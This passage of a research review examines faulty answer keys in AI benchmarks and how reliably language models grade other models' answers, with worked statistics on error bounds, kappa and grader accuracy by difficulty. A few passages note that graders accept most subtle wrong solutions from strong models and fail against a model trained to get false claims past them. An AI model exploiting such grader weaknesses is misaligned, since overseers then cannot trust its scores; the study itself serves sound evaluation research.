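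Phan and colleagues responded by reviewing a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with the key on about 18%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for counting a disagreement. Phan and colleagues had several reviewers look at each question and let its author reply. If they had counted every question on which at least one reviewer dissented, their figure would have been 25%. They defend the stricter rule with cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Some contributors also drew on their own laboratory experience, which reviewers can't confirm by searching the literature.

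This defence is fair, but the question writers who replied to the reviewers had an interest in keeping their questions in, since an accepted question brought co-authorship and sometimes a prize of up to $5,000. In either case, the rate of doubtful answers in this part of the key is several times Astra's error rate on GPQA.

Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public benchmark as a whole. They ran two rounds, each with 300 sampled questions. After the first round, they removed or revised questions of the types that had caused trouble, such as those that depended on rounded numbers. The estimate comes from the second round.

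In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a group at Alibaba that includes the team that develops the Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They had outside experts judge each question, its answer and the worked solution, and had several strong models attempt each question eight times to see whether any of them could reproduce the published answer. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For another 1,143, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs and a third group chose or combined them. The other 689 remain uncertain because the experts could not agree or the question needed knowledge they lacked.

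Only 27% of the benchmark passed without a change. The other 73% didn't necessarily have wrong answers, because some repairs affect only the wording or the worked solution. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average from the revision, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If their scores on the other questions stayed about the same, between 18% (7/40) and 33% (10/30) of the questions had a faulty statement or answer. This rough estimate is consistent with the other audits.

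Using models to check an answer key is circular when the key will then be used to score models. If the experts relied on the models' answers when they repaired a question, the new key would agree with the models more often whether or not it was more accurate. Zhai and colleagues left the final decision to human experts and treated the models' answers as supporting evidence, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

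They also found that a model's confidence was strongly associated with faults in the question or answer. Some of the confident answers marked wrong on Humanity's Last Exam may therefore have been right, but errors in the answer key can't explain most of them. In the tests by Phan and colleagues, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was above 70 percentage points for every model, which is too large to result from a key that is wrong on a fifth or even a third of the questions.

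FrontierMath, whose original problems expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, had the highest published rate of errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were correct. After a full human review, it released a corrected version in June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

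| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Errors were about as common in Tier 4 as in the easier tiers, but they were much harder to fix. Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems and less than 2% of the others. When an expert makes a mistake in a graduate-level problem, another expert can usually correct it, but a research-level problem with a mistake more often has to be dropped from the experiment.

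Digital Applied reports that the correction raised all the models' scores and left their ranking largely unchanged. A wrong answer in the key tends to penalise every good model alike, so uncorrected scores can still show which model is best, but they overstate how many of any one model's labels are wrong.

### Bounds on a model's true error

To see how far a faulty key can distort a model's error rate, let $d$ be the share of items on which the model disagrees with the key, $k$ the share on which the key is wrong, and $e$ the share on which the model is wrong. The benchmark score gives only $d$, and an audit can estimate $k$.

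Wherever the model disagrees with a correct key, the model is wrong. The key is wrong on at most $k$ of the items, so at least $d - k$ of the items must be the model's own errors. For the upper limit, consider any item that the model gets wrong. Either its answer differs from the key, which happens on $d$ of the items, or it matches a wrong key, which can happen on at most $k$. Therefore

$$d - k \le e \le d + k$$

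If $k$ is larger than $d$, the lower limit becomes $k - d$, because the model must then share some of the key's wrong answers.

On the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, $d$ is 38.6% for Opus 5.5. Suppose the key is wrong on 15.4% of them. This figure treats every expert disagreement as a mistake in the key and assumes that the rate for the public set also holds without the image questions. Under these assumptions, the model's true error rate is between 23.2% and 54.0%.

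The position within this range depends on what the model does where the key is wrong:

$$e = d - a + b$$

Here $a$ is the share of items on which the key is wrong and the model is right, and $b$ is the share on which both give the same wrong answer. If they give different wrong answers, the item is correctly counted as a model error. The low end of the range requires the model to be right wherever the key is wrong, and the high end requires it to repeat all of the key's mistakes.

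For Humanity's Last Exam, the high end is unlikely, because the filter against earlier models removed many of the wrong answers that models and authors both tended to give. If $b$ is close to zero, the true error rate of Opus 5.5 in the illustration is between 23.2% and 38.6%, so its published score is more likely to understate its accuracy than overstate it. The score could still overstate accuracy if the model saw the questions and answers in training, since they have been public since early 2025, and learned the key's mistakes along with its correct answers. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to detect this kind of overfitting.

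On an easier benchmark, a few errors in the answer key can make a high score nearly uninformative. Suppose GPQA Diamond's key were wrong on 4% of the questions, and Astra also disagreed with the key on 4%, as it does now. Astra's true error rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 8%. A perfect model would score 96%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes.

### When most models disagree with the key

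One way to try to resolve these doubts is by majority vote, since the key may be wrong if most models reject its answer. Berriche and colleagues tried this in their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, whose questions cover topics such as known software vulnerabilities, attack techniques and defences against them. Their models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to security-specialised models with 8 billion parameters.

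On 1,140 questions, most of the models' answers differed from the key. An automated verifier, a model that could search for sources, checked 998 of these. It rated the key wrong on 238 (23.8%) and right on 653 (65.4%), and the other 107 fell into neither group. Overruling the key on all 998 would have replaced 653 correct labels with wrong ones and corrected at most 238.

Berriche and colleagues point out that the answer key's 23.8% error rate applies only to the flagged questions, not to the benchmarks as a whole. They conclude that disagreement among models is useful for deciding what to check but can't establish that a label is wrong.

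The verifier's verdicts are also model-made references, so the 65.4% could be off in either direction. If the verifier makes the same errors as the other models, it will agree with them too often, and the key was right more often than estimated. The key was right less often than estimated if the verifier relies on the same source as the key and repeats its mistakes.

The same kind of warning was far more reliable for FrontierMath, where the AI-assisted review flagged about a third of the problems and human reviewers then found errors in even more. The subject may be part of the reason. A capable model can work out from a mathematical problem that the published answer is wrong, but it can't work out how an official catalogue classifies a particular software flaw. Catalogues also change after a model's training ends, so ten models can easily share the same outdated answer.

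## Grading answers to questions the model cannot solve

Studies of graders mostly find that a model grades worst on the questions it would itself get wrong. This is a problem when researchers have a model grade solutions instead of writing the answer key, because they count on it to recognise right answers that it could not produce. The model grades better if it has a correct answer to compare with, or if the solution contains something it can check without solving the problem.

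### With no reference answer, the model's own, or a human's

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had the same models answer questions and grade answers to them. Of their 200 questions, 40 came from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a widely used set of two-turn conversations. The other 160 were new questions on business and finance, each of which took about an hour to create. Every question had a correct solution that a person had written or corrected. Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses.

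Three analysts with finance degrees, who could see the human solution, then labelled each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure". Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models served as graders (Gemma could not keep to the required format). In one task, the graders judged a single response. In the other, they picked the better of a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. They did each task with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human solution as the reference.

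GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts on the paired responses, as Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance), was:

| Questions | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's own answers were nearly as useful as human references on the questions it had answered correctly. On the questions it had got wrong, using its own answers gave a kappa of 0.14 with a margin of error of 0.17, so its choices may have been no better than chance. Human references raised kappa to 0.80 on those questions, so GPT-4o could evidently compare a response with a correct solution even when it could not produce one.

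On questions they had answered wrong, all five graders did slightly worse with their own answer as the reference than with no reference. Each drop is within the margin of error, and the pattern did not hold for single responses, where four of the five did slightly better with their own answer. So a grader's own wrong answer clearly doesn't help much, but it is unclear whether it hurts.

A correct reference can matter more than a stronger grader. On single responses, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own references. On paired responses, however, GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.64, and Qwen with human references scored 0.56.

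Krumdick and colleagues also tested wrong references, which they made by editing the human solutions to reach a wrong final answer in the same style. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, graders' kappa was 0.69 when they were given the human solutions, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the edited solutions. It was 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question, so a plausible wrong answer was far worse than an irrelevant one. With the edited solutions, graders accepted few incorrect responses but rejected many correct ones. Occasionally a grader detected the error in the reference and overruled it.

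MT-Bench already used references written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined were incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3. The reference gives 0 because of a sign error, then wrongly states that the three points lie on a line and form no triangle. A grader that relied on this reference would have marked every correct response wrong.

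The design may exaggerate the benefit of human references, because the analysts worked from the same human solutions that the graders received, and some of the agreement may come from this overlap. But GPT-4o's own answers, once people had confirmed them as correct, gave a kappa of 0.61, which is not significantly below the 0.69 for human solutions. Apparently a reference helps if it is correct, whoever wrote it, so human-verified model answers are a possible remedy.

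### True positive and true negative rates

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, and kappa does not show which it does more often. Two rates separate these mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{correct answers accepted}}{\text{all correct answers}} \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{\text{wrong answers rejected}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

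Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. A grader that accepts every answer has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that ran the website experiment, measured both rates in *Variation in Verification*. They took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions, all with known answers, and had 15 models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) attempt each one 64 times. They measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. Each model then graded a sample of the solutions from all 15 models without seeing the correct answer.

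As problems got harder, graders from all the model families accepted a smaller share of correct solutions in all three subjects. The share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no consistent trend. A model that makes reference labels for hard items is therefore especially likely to mark correct solutions as wrong.

This seems to happen because graders often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues had another model read GPT-4o's written reasoning when GPT-4o had rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, 39.1% of these wrongful rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own attempt to solve the problem, and that share rose with difficulty. The figure depends on the other model's reading, though that model had the correct answers. The explanation also doesn't account for the remaining 60% or so of wrongful rejections.

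A simplified grader shows why solving and comparing would affect only one of the two rates. Suppose it accepts a solution only if the final answer matches its own. Let $a$ be its chance of solving the problem and $s$ the chance that, when its own answer is wrong, it happens to match the wrong answer under review. Then

$$\text{TPR} = a \qquad \text{TNR} = 1 - (1-a)\,s$$

The true positive rate falls one for one with the grader's ability to solve the problem. The true negative rate hardly moves if $s$ is small, because two wrong answers to an open question usually differ, and the grader then rejects the wrong solution anyway. With $s$ at 0.1 and equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions:

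| | Grader solves 90% | Grader solves 30% |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| True negative rate | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Rejected solutions that were correct | 9% | 43% |
| Accepted solutions that were wrong | 1% | 19% |

On the harder problems, this grader's "incorrect" verdicts are only slightly more informative than a coin toss, even though the grader still rejects 93% of wrong solutions.

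Multiple-choice questions can push a grader's balanced accuracy below 0.5. If a question has three options and the grader always picks a wrong one, $a$ is 0 and $s$ is one half. The grader then rejects every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25. Zhou and colleagues found graders below 0.5 on hard reasoning questions, some of which have only three options, and they give this explanation. They found no graders below 0.5 on knowledge questions with ten options, where two wrong answers rarely match.

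Zhou and colleagues also tested two models that reason at length before giving a verdict, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Like the other graders, both accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, but they also rejected fewer wrong ones. Since most strong models now reason this way, a researcher should probably expect both kinds of error to increase with difficulty.

### Wrong solutions from strong models

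Graders often accept most wrong solutions, far more than they would if they only solved the problem themselves and compared answers. The share they accept depends heavily on which model wrote the solution. When grading mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

Weak models often make errors that are easy to spot. Zhou and colleagues searched nearly 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers, and found that these became rarer as the models improved. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. The resulting solution reads like a correct one, and a grader that checks it step by step may find no error.

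Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so shared errors may explain part of the drop from 68% to 17%. But nearly every grader in the study, including those from other families, did worse on solutions from stronger models. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 also declined, but less sharply.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and the grader accepts 95% of the correct solutions. If the grader also rejects 68% of the wrong ones, it accepts about 82 solutions, of which about 6 (8%) are wrong. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, it accepts about 93, of which about 17 (18%) are wrong. If it accepted every solution, 20% would be wrong. In oversight experiments, the model being overseen is usually strong by design, so the grader has to label the kind of solutions it judges least accurately.

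Using a stronger model as the grader does not always improve the grading. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's balanced accuracy as a grader rose steadily with its ability to solve them. On problems that the 15 models solved only 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 in mathematics, and in the other two subjects the better solvers were no better at grading. For instance, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of one group of hard mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40%, but they graded equally well.

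Zhou and colleagues think that a grader's verdicts improve only once it can solve that kind of problem fairly reliably, and none of their models could do this on the hard problems. If they are right, the levelling-off was caused by the limits of the models they tested rather than by the problems themselves. A frontier model of 2026 would solve most of these problems, but the same levelling-off would presumably reappear on problems that are hard for that model.

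A model that can solve a problem can still misgrade answers to it, since it may miss a subtle flaw in someone else's argument. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved the easiest mathematics problems nearly every time, but their balanced accuracy as graders on those problems differed by about 0.1.

### Reference answers that the grader would dispute

The obvious remedy is to give the grader a correct answer. VerifyBench, a benchmark by Yan and colleagues, tests graders in this setting. The grader sees a question, a reference answer and a response, and decides whether the response agrees with the reference. Without the reference, graders' accuracy reportedly falls by 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model.

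Grading an answer takes some skill even with the reference in hand. Zhang and Martinez (2026) note in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that a standard rule-based program is right on only 67% of VerifyBench's easier half, mostly because it fails to recognise algebraically equivalent answers. They tested seven open models on a sample of 150 items from that half. The best, Gemma 4 26B, had false acceptance and false rejection rates that added up to 0.094, which means it was right about 95% of the time.

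Researchers often ask a grader the same question several times and take the majority verdict. Zhang and Martinez found that this adds little, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Ten verdicts on the same item carried as much information as one or two independent ones.

A grader may also disregard the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets, replaced the correct reference answers with false ones, and had 13 models grade responses against them. If the correct answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false reference might be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random name from the same dataset. When the reference was Lehmann, the grader should mark a response that named him as correct.

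With the original references, GPT-4o correctly graded 98.5% of responses to a set of science questions. With random replacements for those references, its accuracy fell to 49.8%. Most of the loss came from graders rejecting responses that matched the new reference. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the grader itself would have given. So the graders understood the instructions but followed their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

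This seems to contradict Krumdick and colleagues, whose graders readily followed wrong references, but the difference is probably due to the questions. Their edited references were worked calculations with an error partway through, and a grader without a firm answer of its own had little basis for rejecting them. Lee and colleagues used short facts that the models could reliably recall, and some of their replacements were absurd. They also found larger losses when the new answer was a famous person rather than an obscure one, and when the fact was one that never changes rather than one that changes often.

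Hard items are more like the calculations, in that a grader is likely to follow the reference on most of them, whether the reference is right or wrong. The dangerous exceptions are questions on which the grader is confident in a wrong answer, because it may then overrule a correct human reference.

Newer models are much better at this. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets. Lee and colleagues stress that larger models are not reliably better, which is true of the models of the same type that they compared. But on the science questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. Training seems to make the difference, since telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its loss on those questions from 48.7 points to 66.2.

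A grader that follows its reference faithfully also copies the reference's errors. If the answer key were as disputed as that of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 would grade more predictably than GPT-4o but not always more accurately.

### Where checking is easier than solving

There is a serious argument that graders should do better than this, since checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take a very long search, but checking proposed factors only requires multiplying them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) makes the general case by describing reasoning as a route through a network, in which each point is an intermediate conclusion and each link is a valid step. A solver has to find a whole route from the premises to the answer, while a checker only has to confirm that each link in the proposed route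 exists.

The argument depends on the kind of task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates three:

- With facts, a person or model may recognise a name in a list without being able to recall it.
- With computation, many problems have solutions that are quick to verify but apparently slow to find.
- With aesthetic work, a judge may prefer the better of two poems without being able to write either, but nobody can measure objectively whether the judge is right.

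The advantage is clearest in computation, as in *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of combinatorial problems that ask whether an object with certain properties exists. A model that says yes must produce one, and a program checks the object exactly. Without tools, frontier and near-frontier models averaged 80.5% on the easy version and 42.0% on the hard one. They were much better at deciding that an object existed than at producing a valid one, and the gap was more than 50 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models. The program can check an object without being able to find one, so its labels are as good on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

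That works because a valid object is enough to answer the question. If the right answer is that no such object exists, the checker has nothing comparable to inspect and may have to search as widely as the solver. Similarly, if a response to a multiple-choice question is just the letter B, a grader has to answer the question to check it. The responses in *No Free Labels* and *Variation in Verification* usually included reasoning that graders could check, but the graders still tended to depend on their own ability to solve the problem.

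*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a checker to accept only true claims, take far less work than producing a solution, and hold up against a model that has trained to get false claims past it. The paper argues that such checkers exist only where formal rules determine whether a claim is true, as in proof checking, code execution and games. Human raters and model graders fail the last condition under enough optimization pressure. This standard is too strict for many experiments, since the answering model often hasn't trained against the grader. It does apply to experiments that use the grader's verdicts as a reward or pick the best of many solutions by the grader's score. In the paper's simulation, a grader whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality captured only half of the improvement that a perfect grader would have found among 4,096 candidates.

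Some tasks that look like checking are closer to solving. A researcher may have a model write down in advance which answers are acceptable, as a list, a set of tests or a rubric. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that the model then has no answer to judge and must produce every acceptable answer itself. It tends to leave some out, so the resulting tests reject correct alternatives. The paper accepts that checking is usually easier, but cites one study in which models were better at writing the expected outcomes for software tests than at telling which expected outcomes were right.

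The argument holds best where the solution includes evidence that a mechanical procedure can check. It holds to some extent for worked reasoning, where a grader can check individual steps. For bare answers and unfamiliar facts, a grader gains little without a reference.

### Research-level proofs and long solutions

The questions that current models can't solve increasingly ask for proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how one false intermediate claim can make a whole proof worthless even when every later step is valid, with no visible sign of trouble. Model graders may therefore miss the error, even though proofs should be a favourable case for them, because a proof is supposed to contain every step that a reader needs. The paper studies First Proof, a set of unpublished research questions that ask for full proofs. The mathematicians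 who posed the questions also graded the answers, because no program could.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared how models and experts grade competition mathematics. They started with correct proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points under the official 0-to-7 style of marking. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions. Fourteen models then graded them both with a reference solution and marking scheme and with only the problem and the proof.

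The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for scores on a scale:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often one grader gives $i$ points and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Because the difference is squared, a seven-point disagreement counts 49 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

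The two experts reached an agreement score of 0.76. No model scored above 0.53 when given only the problem and the proof, and none reached 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme. On average, the extra material raised agreement by only 0.06, and a few smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without it. Ospanov and colleagues found that these models often made things up instead of following the reference solution. A majority vote over 16 attempts improved agreement by about 5% compared with a single attempt.

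Three of the four graders for which Ospanov and colleagues give details were too lenient, which matches the earlier finding about strong solvers. With the full material and a majority vote, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2. These graders overlooked the inserted errors or treated them as minor. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of the four, was slightly too strict, by 0.6 points.

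Partial credit is harder to assign than a simple right or wrong, and the experts gave exactly the same score to only 58% of the solutions. Graders might disagree less in an experiment that needs only right or wrong. The test also has only six problems, and stronger models have come out since. But models of this generation do well at competition mathematics, so being unable to solve the problems may not fully explain the poor grading.

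Ospanov and colleagues improved the graders by giving them something more specific to check. The model writes a justification for each of the eight possible scores, then rates how fair each score and its justification are. An algorithm allocates more of these ratings to the most promising scores. With 16 rounds, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 0.30 to 0.57. This supports the idea that judging a concrete proposal is easier than producing one. However, the method needs a reference solution and marking scheme, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

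A grader's prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared four smaller open models with two frontier models on human-graded competition proofs. The open models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A grader's weak result may therefore reflect the prompt it was given.

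*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a procedure for an AI agent to grade research-level mathematics, including written proofs and code for computer algebra systems or Lean. The procedure cut the number of wrongly accepted written proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. For code, agreement with human evaluators rose from 54.2% to 63.3%, so the agent and the humans still disagreed on more than a third of the cases. Even code that Lean checks needs a grader, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement means the same as the original question.

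A grader may also reach the correct verdict on a long solution for the wrong reason. The simplified grader that solves and compares makes many correct rejections only because its own wrong answer differs from the wrong answer it is grading. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws* to distinguish such verdicts from those reached for the right reason. It contains long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and experts have marked or described the error in most of the flawed ones. A grader gets one score for saying whether the solution is flawed and another for identifying the flaw that the experts found. One part of the dataset consists of arguments that give the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason.

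An experimenter who looks only at verdicts would count such arguments as successes. Recchia and colleagues argue that an overseer who succeeds in this way may be using a shortcut that stops working on harder problems, and the same reasoning applies to a model that supplies the reference labels. Model graders are hard to avoid even in their own scoring, where a Claude model decides whether the flaw a grader describes matches the one the expert described. This is easier than finding the flaw, because the expert's description serves as the reference.

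## How one agreement figure hides the errors

Researchers who check AI-made reference labels against an expert's usually report one figure for the whole set, such as 92% agreement. That figure can be high because most of the items are easy, the agreement was measured on easier material, one verdict is much more common than the other, or the model and the expert make the same mistakes. In each case, readers can learn little from it about the labels on the hardest items.

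### Averaging over easy and hard items

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items, and its accuracy falls with difficulty:

| Items | Number | Labels correct | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 98% | 14 |
| Medium | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Hard | 100 | 55% | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 92.1% | 79 |

The hard items make up a tenth of the set but account for 45 of the 79 errors. If the only possible labels are "correct" and "incorrect", the model does little better than a coin toss on the hard items.

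Nobody could tell from the 92.1% alone how many of the 79 errors fall on the hard items. It could be all of them or none. If $e$ is the share of wrong labels in the whole set and $h$ is the share of hard items, the error rate on the hard items can be anything up to $e/h$, which is 79% here. If the hard items were only 5% of the set, every one of their labels could be wrong and the overall figure could still be 92.1%.

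The overall figure also changes with the mix of items, even if the model stays exactly as good at each level:

| Easy / medium / hard items | Overall accuracy | Share of errors on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 80 / 20 | 96.5% | 26% |
| 700 / 200 / 100 | 92.1% | 57% |
| 300 / 300 / 400 | 78.4% | 83% |

A better reference can therefore have a lower agreement figure. A model that correctly labels 99% of easy items, 95% of medium ones and 70% of hard ones would score 86.2% on the last mix, below the weaker model's 92.1% on the original mix.

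Human experts show the same pattern. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how experts, other people and language models label texts. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, but 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. If the disputed texts made up a tenth of a dataset, the experts' overall agreement would still be about 90%. Similarly, in the study by Krumdick and colleagues, GPT-4o's overall kappa of 0.64 combined 0.78 on the questions it had answered correctly with 0.14 on the others.

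A judge can pass an overall reliability test and still be of little use on hard items. *STRIVE* (2026), which tests how well models judge the plausibility of statements, divided 11 judge configurations into six that met its threshold for agreement with people and five that didn't. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 26 points on easy items but only a fraction of that on hard ones. All 11 configurations missed 5 of the 30 items. *STRIVE* attributes this to ambiguity in the items, so the models may not simply be wrong, and it concludes that claims about a judge's reliability should be limited to sufficiently clear items.

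### Agreement measured on easier material

Many researchers cite an agreement figure from someone else's items instead of measuring agreement on their own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known source. It reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. On the MT-Bench conversations, excluding ties, the rates were 85% between GPT-4 and people and 81% between people.

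This figure measures agreement with people's preferences between two chatbot answers, mostly on general questions. Agreement also varied with the difficulty of the comparison, from about 70% when the answers came from models of similar quality to nearly 100% when one model was much better. An experimenter who has to choose between two good answers should expect agreement closer to 70%.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether the figure holds for expert material. They wrote 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and GPT-4 then chose the better answer of each pair. In a follow-up, ten lay people per field did the same.

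| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Agreement returned to the familiar 80% when lay people judged the same answers, so the difficulty of the questions can't fully explain the lower agreement with experts. It also matters whose judgment the model has to match. The experts' comments suggest that GPT-4 tended to prefer the more detailed answer, while psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm an anxious reader, and that it failed to flag advice experts considered harmful. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that developers train models mainly on lay people's preferences, though they didn't test this. The study is also small, and the four-point gain from the expert prompt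 amounts to one request in 25.

GPT-4 is an old model, and average agreement has improved since. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found 13 studies that reported how often model judges agreed with experts. The median was 83%, close to the old figure for general chat. But individual studies ranged from 66% to 96%, so a figure from one healthcare task is a poor guide to another.

In one of the reviewed studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. The first measure is very generous because any verdict counts as agreement when the experts are split. Suppose three experts give yes-or-no verdicts and split on 60% of the items. A judge that guesses at random matches at least one expert on all of those items and on half of the rest, so it scores 80% by this measure and 50% against the majority. The judge in the study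 may have done better than guessing, but the 83% figure is weak evidence of this.

In some recent results, models agree with experts more closely than lay people do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support by chatbots, two model judges reached kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two experts' ratings, while lay people reached 0.41 to 0.53. The comparison covers about 60 items. Averaging the experts' ratings also removes some of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to match than either expert's own ratings.

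*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) compared judges with individual experts on whether an answer states a given claim. Claude Sonnet 5 had an average kappa of 0.59 with an expert, and Jev, a specialised judging model, had 0.55. Two experts had only 0.48 with each other. If everyone's errors were independent, a judge could agree with experts more than they agree with each other only by being more accurate than they are. But a judge may also make the same mistakes as most of the experts, and the paper treats the result as agreement with a noisy panel, not as evidence that the judges are better. The experts' agreement with each other was also below the minimum the study had set in advance for an adequate judge.

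### When one verdict is much more common

Labels on hard questions tend to be lopsided, because most answers are wrong. Suppose 90% of the answers to a set of hard questions are wrong. A grader that marks every answer wrong, without reading any, agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90% (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1), so the grader's kappa is 0.

Kappa exposes this grader only if the researcher calculates it on the hard questions alone. Suppose the set also contains easy questions, on which 90% of the answers are correct, and the grader marks all of those correct:

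| Questions | Answers | Actually correct | Marked correct | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 500 | 90% | 0 |
| Hard | 500 | 50 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 90% | 0.80 |

This grader only separates easy questions from hard ones. At either level, it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it rejects all 50 correct answers to the hard questions. Its overall kappa is still 0.80, which would satisfy most researchers. Correcting for chance over the whole set doesn't reveal this failure, because the correction applies the same rate of correct answers to easy and hard questions.

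Comparing kappas across difficulty levels can also mislead, because kappa depends on the share of answers that are correct. A grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.60 when half the answers are correct. When only a tenth are correct, its kappa falls to 0.35, although it is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reporting the true positive and true negative rates for each difficulty level avoids both problems.

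Correcting for chance can make a large difference to an agreement figure. One study in the healthcare review reported 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 13 judges graded nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. The paper used Scott's pi, which is like kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two parties' combined label rates. One judge, Llama-3 8B, agreed with people on well over 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59.

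Thakur and colleagues also found that judges with more than 90% agreement could score a model more than 10 points away from the human score. A score can't be off by more than the share of verdicts that differ, so the judge presumably agreed with humans less often on that model's answers than it did on average. The human graders agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so unclear questions can't explain the judges' errors.

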